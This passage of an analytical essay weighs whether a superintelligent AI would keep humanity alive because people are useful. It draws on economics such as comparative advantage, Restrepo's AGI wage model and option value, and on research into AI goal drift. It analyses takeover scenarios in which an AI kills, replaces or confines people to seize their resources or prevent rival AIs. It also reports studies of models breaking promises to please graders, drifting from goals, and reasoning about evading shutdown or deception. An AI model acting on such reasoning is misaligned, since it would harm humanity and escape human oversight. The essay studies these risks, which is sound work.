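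Feng Guo's group at Indiana University used brain organoids, small balls of tissue grown from human stem cells, to help recognize speakers. In 2023 they sent recordings of eight people saying Japanese vowels into an organoid as patterns of electrical pulses, and an ordinary computer program learned to identify the speaker from the organoid's response. Accuracy rose from about 51% to 78% with training. A cheap microchip could do better, so nobody would yet choose living tissue for its performance, but both experiments show that neurons can learn something useful outside the body.

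This is a serious problem for premise 3. The best argument for using brains as hardware is the first row of the energy table, where 20 watts of neurons outperform an H100 by a factor of 18. That row describes brain tissue rather than whole people, so an AI that wanted this efficiency could grow neurons in tanks, without muscles or sleep, feed them sugar and oxygen, and arrange them so that electrodes reached all of them. The more efficient neurons turn out to be, the more the AI would gain by doing this, and it would need little from people beyond a few stem cells.

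A defender can answer that a brain's capability comes from its organisation, which loose neurons lack. That organisation comes from a genetic plan and then from years of living in a body among other people, and nobody knows how to reproduce it in a tank. The cultures that played Pong had about a hundred-thousandth as many neurons as a person, and nothing like a person's structure. So neurons may become really powerful only as part of something like a growing child. An AI that wanted such hardware would then have a reason to raise brains with bodies and experiences, but it would choose the bodies and experiences that made the best processors.

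## Whether keeping people would be worth its cost

An AI could find a use for people's ideas or brains and still conclude that keeping people would take more resources than it was worth. Premise 4 would then fail. Its defenders usually appeal to *comparative advantage*, the ability to make something at a lower opportunity cost than a trading partner, even one who is better at making everything. The opportunity cost of using a resource is what the resource would have yielded in its best other use.

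A forum post called *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example with two goods, hamburgers and cat videos.

| | Energy to make a hamburger | Energy to make a cat video |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 10,000 joules | 10,000 joules |
| AI | 5 joules | 20 joules |

The AI needs far less energy than a person to make either a video or a hamburger, but it could make four hamburgers with the energy it uses for one video, while a person could make only one. Suppose the person trades one video for two of the AI's hamburgers. The person spends 10,000 joules on the video and receives hamburgers that would have taken 20,000 joules to make. The AI spends 10 joules on the hamburgers and receives a video that would have taken it 20. Both would gain at any rate between one and four hamburgers per video. David Ricardo used the same reasoning in 1817 to explain why a country can benefit from trading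 with a less productive one. It holds however large the gap in ability is, as long as the two sides give up different amounts of one product to make the other.

### What the example leaves out

The AI saves only 10 joules on each video, and it could easily use more than that ordering the video, waiting for it and checking that it has a cat in it.

The example also leaves out the energy needed to keep the person alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, or 8.6 million joules a day. Even if a person could put all of that into making videos, they would make 864 a day and save the AI 8,640 joules, a thousandth of the energy they used. This doesn't matter to a person with their own food supply, but a person who had to buy energy from the AI would soon starve, because the AI would never pay more than 20 joules for a video that takes a person 10,000 joules to make. Comparative advantage guarantees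 only that there is some wage at which the AI would hire people, and that wage may be too low to live on.

Sotala and Yampolskiy illustrate this with horses, an example they take from the economic historian Gregory Clark. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, after engines had taken over much of their work. Clark points out that every horse could have stayed employed at a low enough wage, but that wage "did not pay for their feed". *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, from If Anyone Builds It, puts the eventual fall at more than 80% from a peak around 1910. A few of the remaining horses still had useful work, and others had owners who were fond of them.

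People have some advantages over horses, since they can learn new trades, save money and own the field they live on. Ownership is probably the most important of these, but it helps only if the AI respects it. The post about cat videos argues that the AI would have a strong incentive not to. Trading saves the AI 10 joules, while seizing the person's 10,000 joules could let it make 500 videos. If a failed attempt meant losing only the trade, seizure would be worth trying at any chance of success above one in a thousand.

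Sotala and Yampolskiy note that the argument from trade assumes the AI has no will or opportunity to eliminate people and trade with a better partner instead. In the example, a machine that made videos for 5 joules each could turn the person's 10,000 joules into 2,000 videos. An AI that can design other minds could give them whatever strengths it lacks. These minds might not want anything in return. Nate Soares raises this possibility in *But why would the AI kill us?*, where the replacement is a drone.

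Soares also discusses the risk that people, if left alone, might build a second superintelligence with different goals. He thinks it would be easier for the AI to kill everyone than to monitor them well enough to prevent this while they tried to evade it. That may be true early on, but later the AI might only need to control the factories that make advanced chips, which are few, enormous and hard to hide.

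All these costs fit into one test. Let B be what the AI gains from people, r the resources they use, and λ (lambda) what the AI would gain from one more unit of resources in its best other use. Let K be the cost of dealing with people, including the risk they pose, and X the cost of getting rid of them. The AI does better by keeping people if

B + X > λ × r + K.

If K and X are small, this becomes B/r > λ, which means people must return more per unit of resource than its best alternative use would. Comparative advantage shows only that B can be greater than zero.

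### Taxing people instead of robbing them

The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, gives the best recent defence of the idea that a powerful and selfish AI would hold back. His AI cares nothing for people and wants zinc, which they own. If it seizes all the zinc this year, it gains S, but people then have little reason to produce more, and it gets only s in each later year. If it takes a moderate share, it gets T every year. Let δ be the weight it gives to next year compared with this year. Taxing people is at least as good as robbing them if

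δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T.

For example, if S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the AI will tax people rather than rob them when δ is at least two thirds. If δ is 0.95, taxing them forever is worth 800 and robbing them 290. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since a digital mind has no natural lifespan. He compares it to a dictator who has a stake in his country's prosperity because he takes a share of it.

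Thompson describes other ways people could protect themselves. If several AIs rule different territories, people can move to a less greedy one. If an AI will deal with them only once, they can refuse to produce more than they need to live on until it pays in advance, since it can't steal what they haven't made yet. He concludes that the worst outcome happens only if the AI is short-sighted and people can neither punish it nor leave.

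But Thompson's AI never has the option of removing people and mining the zinc itself. He argues in a footnote that it would have better uses for its thinking, such as interstellar engineering, and so would leave zinc to people. That might not be true of an AI that could build simple mining machines. Suppose it takes everything this year, removes the people and then gets 60 units a year from the machines. With δ at 0.95, this is worth 1,240 units before the cost of the machines. The AI could pay anything less than 440 units for them and still do better than by taxing people. Here patience makes the AI more likely to remove people, because a patient AI will accept a large one-off cost for a higher income later. His argument therefore holds only while people are the best miners available.

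### What human work is worth when computers can do all of it

To apply the test, we need some idea of how large B could be. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, offers a way to estimate it, although his subject is wages and not human survival. He imagines an economy with artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of useful work with enough computing. For each task ω, the amount of work done is

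X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω)/α(ω),

where L is human labour, Q is the computing spent on the task, and α is how much computing it takes to replace one unit of human labour. AGI means that α is finite for every task, although it may be very large. Restrepo also assumes that total computing keeps growing without limit.

He measures a person's skill in *compute-equivalent units*, the amount of computing needed to replace them at the hardest task they can do. If replacing a nurse at the three tasks she can do would take 1, 2 and 5 units, her skill is worth 5 units, because she saves the most computing by doing the third task.

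Restrepo divides work into bottleneck tasks, which must expand if the economy is to keep growing, and supplementary tasks, which needn't. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck task and live music a supplementary one. Human labour is limited while computing keeps growing, so any bottleneck task left entirely to people would hold back the rest of the economy. The AI therefore ends up doing some of every bottleneck task, even those in which people have a comparative advantage, rather than dividing the tasks with people as Ricardo's theory might seem to suggest. From then on, an hour of human work on a bottleneck task only frees the computing that would otherwise have done it.

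For example, suppose an economy's output is the square root of research × repairs, and replacing one person takes 4 units of computing in research but 1 in repairs. Its ten people all do research, which saves 40 units, so with 100 units of computing the economy has the equivalent of 140. Output is highest when half of this goes to each task, which gives the work of 17.5 people in research and 70 in repairs, and an output of 35. Without people, output would be 25.

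| Units of computing | Output without people | Output with ten people | People's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 35 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 250 | 260 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 2,510 | 0.4% |

People always add exactly 10. If every task is a bottleneck, Restrepo proves that output approaches

Y = A × (Q + H),

where Q is now the economy's total computing, H is the sum of everyone's compute-equivalent units, and A is the output from one unit of computing. Computing and labour used to multiply each other's effects, and now they merely add up. In a competitive market, each person earns A times their own compute-equivalent units, which is the value of the computing they save. In the example A is a quarter, so each person earns 1. The wage doesn't fall to zero, because computing always has another use, but it also stops rising with the economy. People who do supplementary work that AI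 leaves alone earn less than this limit, since otherwise it would pay to automate their work too.

People are worth much more just before AI learns to do their job than just after. If only people could do research in this economy, and it had 10,000 units of computing for repairs, each of the ten people would earn about 16. As soon as the AI learned to do research, their pay would drop to 1. Restrepo expects sudden losses like this if computing is plentiful but no one yet knows how to automate the work. If computing is scarce, he expects people to move out of automated tasks more gradually.

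The formula also limits labour's share of all income to at most

H / (Q + H).

For eight billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, the central estimate for a human brain, H is 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s.

| Computing by machines | Upper limit on labour's share |
|---|---|
| 2 × 10²² FLOP/s, roughly the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 | 99.8% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP/s | 0.8% |
| 10⁵⁴ FLOP/s, a figure Restrepo cites for the distant future | effectively zero |

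The formula applies only once AI can do every kind of work, so the first row isn't a forecast. Restrepo's range for the brain's computing power goes up to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At that figure, the limit would still be 89% when machines reached 10²⁷ FLOP/s, but it would fall to 0.8% by 10³⁰. His title comes from this decline. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of all people stopped working today, but that "we would not be missed" in a world with AGI.

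The test for premise 4 is whether the land and energy that keep ten people alive could run more than 40 units of computing. People's share of the economy can be small without deciding this, because ten people add 10 units to a rich economy just as they do to a poor one, and an AI would still want those units if keeping the people used none of its resources. On the central estimate for the brain, people fail the test at their average energy use, because chips in a data centre would do about three times as much computing with the same power. They would pass easily if they used only what their bodies need.

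Several things could change this result. Leaving out the cost of making the chips favours the AI, while leaving out the energy needed to grow food favours people, since 100 watts of food takes far more than 100 watts of sunlight to produce. The estimate for the brain is very uncertain, and replacing a person's actual work may take much less computing than matching everything their brain does.

### Whose economy is it?

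However, Restrepo proves that, if computing and labour are the only scarce resources, total wages can't end up lower than they were before computers took over any work. If a small but representative group moved to a zone without AI, they would produce what they used to. A competitive economy already maximises output, so the move could not increase the total. The group must therefore have been earning at least as much before the move as they would produce in the zone. In the tiny economy, ten people with no computers would produce 5 units in total, or half a unit each, while each of them earns 1 unit alongside AI.

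The proof assumes that land is available for the zone. Restrepo accepts that it breaks down if production also depends on other limited resources, because the people in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He replies that AGI should help expand the supply of land and energy, and that people would still gain overall because they own these resources as well as their labour. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast by Seth Benzell and Fradkin about the paper, Benzell objects that this is like assuming there will always be a forest where anyone can cut some wood, when a very powerful AI might need the wood first.

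The model assumes that property rights hold and markets are competitive. These assumptions are reasonable for the paper's purpose, but they remove most of the danger that premise 4 is about. Restrepo's reasoning about what human work would be *worth* could still apply to a superintelligence that answered to nobody, but his conclusion that people would *receive* that amount would not.

Some economists think property rights could survive even when people are no longer productive. Sotala and Yampolskiy report Robin Hanson's view that people should care less about whether AIs share their values than about whether AIs obey the law. Younger people could take the savings of the retired but don't, and AIs might let humanity retire in the same way. The comparison has a gap, since young people expect to be old one day and an AI doesn't expect to become human. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that a much cleverer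 AI could respect people's property rights and still ruin them by persuading them to make one bad trade after another.

Neil Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, raise several objections to Restrepo's model:

- Some work may need a human. Computing can't replace athletes, because people watch sport for human struggle and achievement.
- The model has constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both computing and labour doubles output. A shortage of something else, such as rare earth minerals, could prevent this.
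- If the owners of AI systems gained overwhelming political power, workers might not be paid what their work adds.
- Restrepo takes the growth of computing as given. For ordinary microprocessors, the yearly improvement in performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013.

Many human jobs would survive for the same reason as athletes' jobs, but only in an economy with human customers. Benzell's example is a Jewish ceremony in which the parents of a firstborn son pay five silver coins to a member of the priestly family. Andrey Fradkin suggests a virtual priest could collect the money, and Benzell answers that a human rabbi would decide whether that counted. Either way, the payment has value because people care about the tradition. Neil Thompson and colleagues note that Restrepo's formula for output combines what the economy can make with what consumers want. If the only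 consumer were an AI that cared about neither sport nor ceremonies, athletes and priests would add nothing to output.

Slower growth in computing would help people more, since each person's work would stay a larger share of the total for longer. But Epoch AI estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar is improving by around 30% a year, which is faster than those older microprocessors were improving at the end. A shortage of minerals or energy could help or hurt people, because it would slow the AI's growth but also raise λ, the value to the AI of whatever people were using.

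Neil Thompson and colleagues also point out that growth can continue without human workers even if an AI can't do every task, which is worse for people than anything in Restrepo's paper. The AI only has to do a set of tasks that are enough, when they all expand together, for output to grow without limit.

### Cheap but not free

The simplest reply is that keeping people would take very little energy. Human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts in total, roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI that could use the whole solar system might hardly miss that energy.

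*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Yudkowsky, 2024) argues that an AI wouldn't spare Earth just because doing so would take a tiny share of its resources. Suppose an AI surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. If it left a gap for Earth's sunlight, it would give up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the energy it could collect. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had about $170 billion at the time, and the same fraction of that is $77. Arnault could easily give a stranger $77, but he probably won't.

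People might instead try to trade for the sunlight, which Yudkowsky compares to selling Arnault a biscuit for $77. Even if the biscuit were worth that much to Arnault, he wouldn't pay $77 if he could get one for less elsewhere. To keep its sunlight through trade, Earth would have to use it to produce more of what the AI wants than the AI could produce with the same sunlight. Yudkowsky thinks it would be rather odd if Earth could do this.

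He is right that being rich isn't a reason to waste money. An AI with an income of a trillion units would give up 450 of them by leaving the gap, and if people returned only 400, it would be 50 units better off without them. But if people's ideas raised the AI's income by even one part in a billion, they would more than make up for the whole planet's sunlight.

The loss to an AI from removing people, X, might also be enough to save them. In the discussion below Yudkowsky's essay, one commenter points out that the United States could easily occupy Costa Rica but has too little to gain. For people to survive, the AI would have to lose more from the fight and the damage to its reputation with other AIs than it gained, but that loss could be small. Others answered that an AI with advanced nanotechnology could kill everyone with almost no loss to itself, and that energy collected sooner would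 let it reach more distant stars before the expansion of the universe carried them out of range. Both sides could be right about different times, because an AI would lose a great deal by attacking people while it depended on them to run power stations and chip factories, but might lose very little once it matured.

The AI might also have enough resources without taking everything. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) models a "jungle economy", where anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. The AI ends up with all the resources unless its goal is best served by fewer, in which case some are left for people. Game-playing programs can behave either way. Yudkowsky observes that the chess program Stockfish fights for every pawn. A commenter replied that KataGo, a Go program that chooses moves based on its chance of winning, will sometimes pass when further moves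 wouldn't improve that chance, even if it could still take territory.

A superintelligence with a limited goal might similarly leave Earth alone. Yudkowsky doubts that all superintelligences would have such goals, because companies make more money from AIs that try harder and would replace one that left with only a single solar panel. Even an AI that avoids effort might build a harder-working one to do its work. An AI that left people alone because it had enough would spare them without needing them, so this case would not support premise 4.

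### Keeping people just in case

So far we have assumed that the AI knows what people are worth. If it doesn't, it has a reason to wait, because it can get rid of people later but might be unable to bring them back. The 2023 open letter asking a future superintelligence to spare humanity begins with this argument. It says the AI should expect to learn much more than it knows now and might discover a use for people that nobody has thought of. Restoring them after killing them would probably take a lot of resources. The letter also asks for a few centuries for people to look for ways to be useful.

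In *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, Brennan-Marquez makes a related argument with a story about bees. In 10,000 BC, some clever bees worry that humans will become powerful enough to wipe them out. The danger is real, but the bees overlook pollination, which would be so hard to replace that people now have good reason to protect them. An AI might find humans just as hard to replace, or it might keep them because they could turn out to be. Brennan-Marquez also describes Ethiopian wolves that walk among gelada monkeys without eating their young, apparently because the monkeys help the wolves find rodents.

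The story supports premise 4 only if premise 3 is true. People protect bees because pollinating crops by hand is slow and expensive. If cheap robots could do it better, farmers would have much less reason to keep hives. People also don't protect all bees equally. Beekeepers house and sometimes feed their honeybees, while many species of wild bee have declined as people took over their habitat. Keeping people could also carry a risk that keeping bees does not, because people might build a rival to the AI.

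Option value is a better argument because it doesn't require people to be useful now. Let p be the chance that the AI will discover a use for people during the next century, V what that use would be worth, R the cost of re-creating people if it had killed them, and C the cost of keeping them for the century. Ignoring later centuries and the cost of removal, waiting is worthwhile if

p × (the smaller of V and R) > C.

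Suppose keeping everyone costs 1 unit, there is a 1% chance of discovering a use for them worth 500 units, and nobody knows how to bring people back. Keeping them is then worth 5 units on average, so the AI should do it. If it could instead re-create people from stored DNA and records for 50 units, keeping them would only give it a 1% chance of saving those 50 units. That is worth half a unit, which is less than the cost of keeping them. The open letter somewhat undermines its own case by asking an AI that is determined to kill everyone to make sure first that it could restore them, since that ability would give it less reason to keep people alive.

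Option value also falls as the AI learns. After a century of study without finding a use for people, it might reasonably lower p from 1% to 0.1%, and the option would again be worth half a unit. One reader, who answered the letter in the role of an AI with a goal unrelated to people, said it would probably keep them in some form while it was unsure, since that would take so few resources. But it would eventually work out the best strategy, so it would not keep them for long out of uncertainty. The AI might lower p more slowly if the use depended on a future event, such as meeting aliens, because thinking harder wouldn't make the event happen sooner.

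The risk from people could outweigh the option even at the start. If people had one chance in 10,000 per century of building a rival that would make the AI lose 100,000 units, the expected loss from that risk alone would be 10 units a century, twice what the option is worth.

An AI that wanted to keep its options open could use fewer resources and face less risk by keeping fewer people. A reserve of 10,000 would use about 1/800,000 of the resources that eight billion people do and would be much easier to watch. If the reserve preserved 99% of the option, keeping everybody else would add 0.05 units of option value but use resources worth almost 1 unit. Option value would protect billions of people only if the unknown use needed billions of them, such as finding an idea that only one person in a billion would ever have.

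## Whether an AI that found people useful would care about them or treat them well

A farmer looks after a useful tractor but sells it for scrap when a better one comes out. If premises 1 to 4 all held, an AI would have the same kind of reason to look after people. But most defenders of the argument expect the AI to want people to live, and to live well, even when it has nothing to gain from them, so they need to explain how it would come to want this.

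### Boredom and company

One reader replied that Turchin's letter should also appeal to an AI's boredom and loneliness. The reader argued that any advanced mind goes mad without enough input, because nothing outside it interrupts its loops of thought, so an AI that killed everyone might regret it too late. The reader's example was Voldemort in Yudkowsky's fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, who has many followers who obey him blindly and one intellectual equal, Harry, who criticises and surprises him. The reader thought Voldemort would have found eternal life very dull without Harry.

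Being sentient doesn't make a creature lonely. Octopuses are probably sentient, and British law has treated them as such since 2022, but most live alone and seem to do fine. Heylighen describes feelings as stand-ins for natural selection. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it, and the brain systems behind curiosity and attachment guide behaviour in a similar way. On this account, people feel lonely because their ancestors did badly on their own. An AI has no such ancestors, so if it had feelings at all, it might be content alone, or fear things that no person has ever feared.

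An AI might still acquire something like loneliness from human writing, or its makers might build it in. It would then have easier remedies than preserving humanity, such as designing companions that thought at its own speed and shared its interests. If it thought a thousand times faster than people do, waiting one second for a person's reply would feel like waiting about 17 minutes. It might also be able to switch the loneliness off, although an AI that valued friendship for its own sake would probably refuse, just as a happily married person would refuse a pill that made them indifferent to their spouse.

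The Voldemort example also supports less than the reader wanted, because Voldemort's reason for sparing Harry doesn't apply to anyone else. A lonely AI might likewise want a hundred interesting friends, or even a few thousand, but it is hard to see why it would need eight billion.

Sentience might help in another way, since a mind that has suffered knows what suffering is like. That knowledge may be necessary for sympathy, but it doesn't determine who receives sympathy. The same reader admires orcas, which are tender towards their own group and, in the reader's words, sadistic towards outsiders. People also know what pain is, and they have still kept billions of hens in cages.

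### An AI that finds people interesting

Elon Musk has based a plan for AI safety on curiosity. *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* quotes an early version, in which he said a maximally curious AI would be good for people because "humanity is just much more interesting than not". He gave a longer version in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The mission of Musk's company xAI is to understand the universe, and he said an AI with that mission would want to know what becomes of humanity. It would therefore find it "much less interesting to eliminate humanity than to see humanity grow and prosper". He said Mars is fairly boring by comparison because it is only rocks.

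Patel objected that people are also trying to understand the universe, yet they aren't expanding chimpanzees' territory. Musk answered that people could exterminate chimpanzees but have chosen to give them protected zones. In another interview, reported in Axios' *Elon Musk*, he used the same comparison as a warning, saying that humans had pushed the other primates into "a very small habitat". Both descriptions are accurate. Chimpanzees numbered perhaps a million in 1900 and number a few hundred thousand at most today.

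The treatment of chimpanzees also shows that curiosity can harm its subjects. In 1973 researchers took a newborn chimpanzee called Nim from his mother to find out whether he could learn sign language. When they had enough data, they sent him back to the institute where he was born, which later sold him to a laboratory that tested vaccines. He got out because some people cared what happened to him. *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful* raises the same worry about AI, which might be curious about the effects of different methods of torture.

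Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on artificial curiosity for decades, expects AIs to lose interest in people. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Juergen Schmidhuber* episode, he said AIs would be fascinated by life and by their own origins only until they understood them. After that, other AIs would be their most interesting source of information. The headline of The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017) makes his view sound close to Musk's, but it doesn't mention that the interest would fade.

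This follows from how he defines curiosity. In his theory, a curious system earns a reward for improving its model of the world, and the reward is

bits needed to describe the data with the old model − bits needed with the new model.

Suppose an AI needs 1,000 bits to describe a person's day. It then finds a better model that needs only 800, which earns it a reward of 200. Further study lowers the figure to 795, for a reward of 5, after which it stops falling. The person is still mostly unpredictable, but the AI has stopped learning, so it has no more reason to watch.

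Schmidhuber isn't worried by this. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he said that most beings are mostly interested in others like themselves, and that people don't kill all the ants just because people are smarter. This is a different argument, since it relies on the AI's lack of interest in people. It would protect them only where the AI wanted nothing they were using. Otherwise, the AI might take what it wanted without checking whether that harmed them, as a builder might pour concrete without checking for ants' nests.

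### The symmetry example

Yudkowsky and Soares think arguments like Musk's seem plausible partly because "truth" and "curiosity" are attractive words. In If Anyone Builds It, they test the reasoning on a more neutral goal by imagining an AI that loves symmetry. Such an AI could rearrange the atoms in people into something far more symmetrical, and build factories that made symmetrical objects much faster than people do. Most readers will therefore see the flaw in arguing that it would cherish people because the human body has matching left and right halves and because people make many car wheels.

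Yudkowsky and Soares then suppose that the AI has some odd notion of symmetry by which humans score highest. It would still have no reason to be satisfied with the humans alive today. It could clone the most symmetrical person, or engineer more symmetrical ones, and store them all in whatever way took the least space. The two say the same reasoning applies to an AI that loves truth, beauty or simple explanations. Whatever it measures, they argue, living people will not get the highest possible score, and free and happy people are even less likely to.

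If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* argues that a superintelligence might have no curiosity. Chess programs win without feeling determined, and an AI could likewise test hypotheses without being fascinated by them. An AI that valued its own history might keep people only as frozen brains or a digital file.

Musk gave his best answer when Patel pointed out that people are less interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into. He said that variety matters as well as quantity. If the AI got rid of humanity, it would gain a very small number of extra robots, all identical, and lose everything it might have learned from people.

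Whether this works depends on how the AI adds things up. Let x be the resources it gives to each kind of thing, and w how interesting it finds that kind. If its total interest is the sum of w × x, it should give everything to the kind with the highest w, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. But if interest has diminishing returns, so that the total is the sum of w × ln x, the best plan is to give each kind

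its own w / the sum of all the w's

as a share of the resources. People would then do well even if they were a minor interest. If they made up only one two-billionth of the total, they would get slightly more than the share of the Sun's output that falls on Earth. Logarithms are a generous assumption, because under them the AI never gives up any kind of thing entirely, and gentler diminishing returns could still leave people with nothing.

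An AI that loved variety for its own sake might well keep humanity, and Yudkowsky and Soares are too quick if they mean that only the single most interesting thing would survive. Their second step is harder to answer. The AI would use humanity's share of resources for whatever made humanity most interesting to it, and history's most absorbing periods were often terrible to live through. Musk told Patel that his predictions were probabilities, not certainties. He also said he would remind Grok, xAI's model, "that's your daddy", which appeals to family feeling, not curiosity.

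### Can a means become an end?

An AI that began with no special interest in people might develop one by working with them. Something similar happens to people. John Stuart Mill observed in 1861 that people first want money for what it buys, but some come to want the money more than anything it could buy. In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport called this *functional autonomy*. One of his examples was a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living and still longs for the sea after becoming a rich banker. This happens partly through association, because something that regularly comes before a reward can start to feel rewarding too. Colleagues become friends in a similar way, and often stay friends after one of them changes jobs.

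But people already have the capacity to form attachments, and even they don't become attached to everything useful; hardly anyone grows fond of a parking meter. The human examples show that a mind with this capacity may become attached to something that was at first merely useful, but not that usefulness would produce attachment in a mind without the capacity.

Training might also turn a means into an end, though by a different process. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers an AI that secretly wants something other than reward and seeks high reward in training only to protect that goal. If it never has to do anything in training except earn reward, its other motives may fade, because a simpler network could just pursue reward. People could benefit from the same process. For example, if an AI nearly always did better in training when it consulted a person,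 it might end up wanting to consult people without checking whether doing so helps.

Training would give an AI an urge to consult people only if their advice were useful almost every time. If it helped only sometimes, training would favour an AI that could tell when to ask. If people contributed less as the AI improved, further training would weaken the urge. Even a lasting urge to consult people would be different from wanting them to be well.

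An AI can also confuse means and ends when it learns from what people choose. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. Her AI assistant can't tell from her choice whether she likes vegetables or only wants to be healthy. The paper shows that common methods of learning people's goals fail to separate means from ends, which leads to very bad results in some environments. An AI that had watched people ask experts for help might conclude that asking experts is good in itself, and keep asking whether or not the experts wanted to answer.

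Researchers have looked for early signs of this in language models. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) calls it *intrinsification*, meaning that an AI adopts a means, such as making money, as a permanent goal. The researchers had models manage a simulated investment fund. Each model's real goal was to cut the carbon emissions of the companies it held, but it was told to pursue profit first, until the fund reached a certain size. Three of the four models drifted substantially from the emissions goal, either continuing to buy profitable polluters or failing to sell the ones they had. The fourth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, showed no drift in what it bought in 240 runs.

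The drift may have been closer to habit than to a new desire. Arike and colleagues replaced the models' earlier replies with meaningless strings, and the models drifted more as the number of these replies grew. This suggests that they were partly copying the pattern of the preceding text. Most drifted much less when a single long message filled the same space.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with models from 2025. These models consistently identified when the temporary goal had ended, and most then drifted little, except Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they took over from an older model that had already drifted, after the longer of two temporary phases, only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered. The others mostly invested new money correctly but kept the old shares.

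In a small experiment, a language model seemed attracted to a useful object even when it didn't need it. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the model find its way through grids where it sometimes needed a key to open a door. When they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Perhaps it had learned from its training text that keys are worth having. But this was one fairly small model, and it still reached the goal in almost every run.

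All these goals came from prompts. The best evidence about goals that come from training is in Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. In training, an automated grader scores a model's work, and the scores are meant only to teach the model what the developers want. To test whether a model follows the grader or the developers, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of it on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while the company's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies were then given a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise.

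They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. A version from early in the run broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader wanted the task finished, and 24% when it believed the grader wanted honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. So training had made the model care much more about the grader's preferences, or at least act as if it did. The method can't show whether a model wants the grader's approval as an end in itself or as a means of protecting some other goal.

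More training doesn't always strengthen motives of this kind. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave 76 test scenarios to successive versions of the small model OLMo-3-7B and counted the answers whose reasoning involved things like evading shutdown or deceiving people. The share rose from 25% to 46% early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 12% by the end. Two AI judges agreed on only about 69% of the answers, and the researchers point out that such answers don't establish a model's internal goals.

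None of these studies tests whether an AI that had long found people useful would go on caring about them. Researchers could train some models on tasks where they need a human partner's help, and others on tasks where the help comes from a second AI. They could then make the partner useless and test whether a model would still give up some of its own reward to prevent harm to the partner. If the first group gave up more for people than the second did, then having needed people's help would have made the models more willing to protect them, even after that help stopped being useful.

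Even if an AI grew fond of people because they were useful, that fondness might not last in a superintelligence. If Bostrom is right that agents try to keep their final goals unchanged, an AI that wanted paperclips would see its growing fondness for people as a fault and try to correct it. Defenders of the idea that usefulness leads to care would have to hope that the fondness became part of the AI's goals early, before it could inspect itself. The AI would then protect it as firmly as any other goal.

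### What happens to useful animals

Without such attachment, people would have to rely on premise 5, that the best way to use them is to keep them alive and free. In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare people in this position to hens. They argue that hens are the most efficient way anyone has to make eggs, and that farms run by people who mainly cared about the number of eggs therefore kept them in extremely unpleasant conditions. The standard battery cage, which the European Union banned in 2012, gave each hen 550 square centimetres, less than a sheet of A4 paper.

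A farmer who wants eggs has some reason to keep hens healthy, because dead hens don't lay. But the farmer wants the most eggs for the money, not the most eggs per hen. Suppose a barn holds 100 hens that each lay 300 eggs a year, or 30,000 in total. If the farmer doubles the flock to 200, crowding might reduce each hen to 250 eggs, but the barn would produce 50,000. The crowding is profitable if the extra 20,000 eggs are worth more than the feed and care for the added hens.

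Farmers have also bred hens to lay far more eggs than their wild ancestor, which lays perhaps a dozen a year. If Anyone Builds It adds that breeders have given some meat chickens breasts so large that they can't walk. Hatcheries kill billions of male chicks a year because they will never lay eggs and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat. Their usefulness to people has made chickens by far the most common birds on Earth, but it has been very bad for most of them. Improvements in their lives came largely from people who cared about the hens' welfare as well as their eggs.

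The comparison has limits, because a hen's work is physical and people would be supplying ideas. But an AI would have most of the farmer's options and several others. It could breed people for the abilities it wanted and raise only the children who showed promise. If it learned to make emulations, it could scan a few outstanding minds and run as many copies as it liked. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson predicts that even in a competitive economy of emulations, most would be copies of fewer than a thousand people, chosen for their productivity, and would spend most of their lives working. An AI that worried about all its copies thinking alike could keep a few thousand different people instead.

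### Does originality need freedom?

Defenders of premise 5 can answer that originality, unlike eggs, declines under control. A 1985 study by the psychologist Teresa Amabile offers some evidence for this. She had 72 young writers write two short poeach. Before the second poem, one group spent a few minutes ranking reasons for writing such as enjoying playing with words, while another ranked reasons such as impressing teachers or making money. Judges rated the latter group's second poems as less creative.

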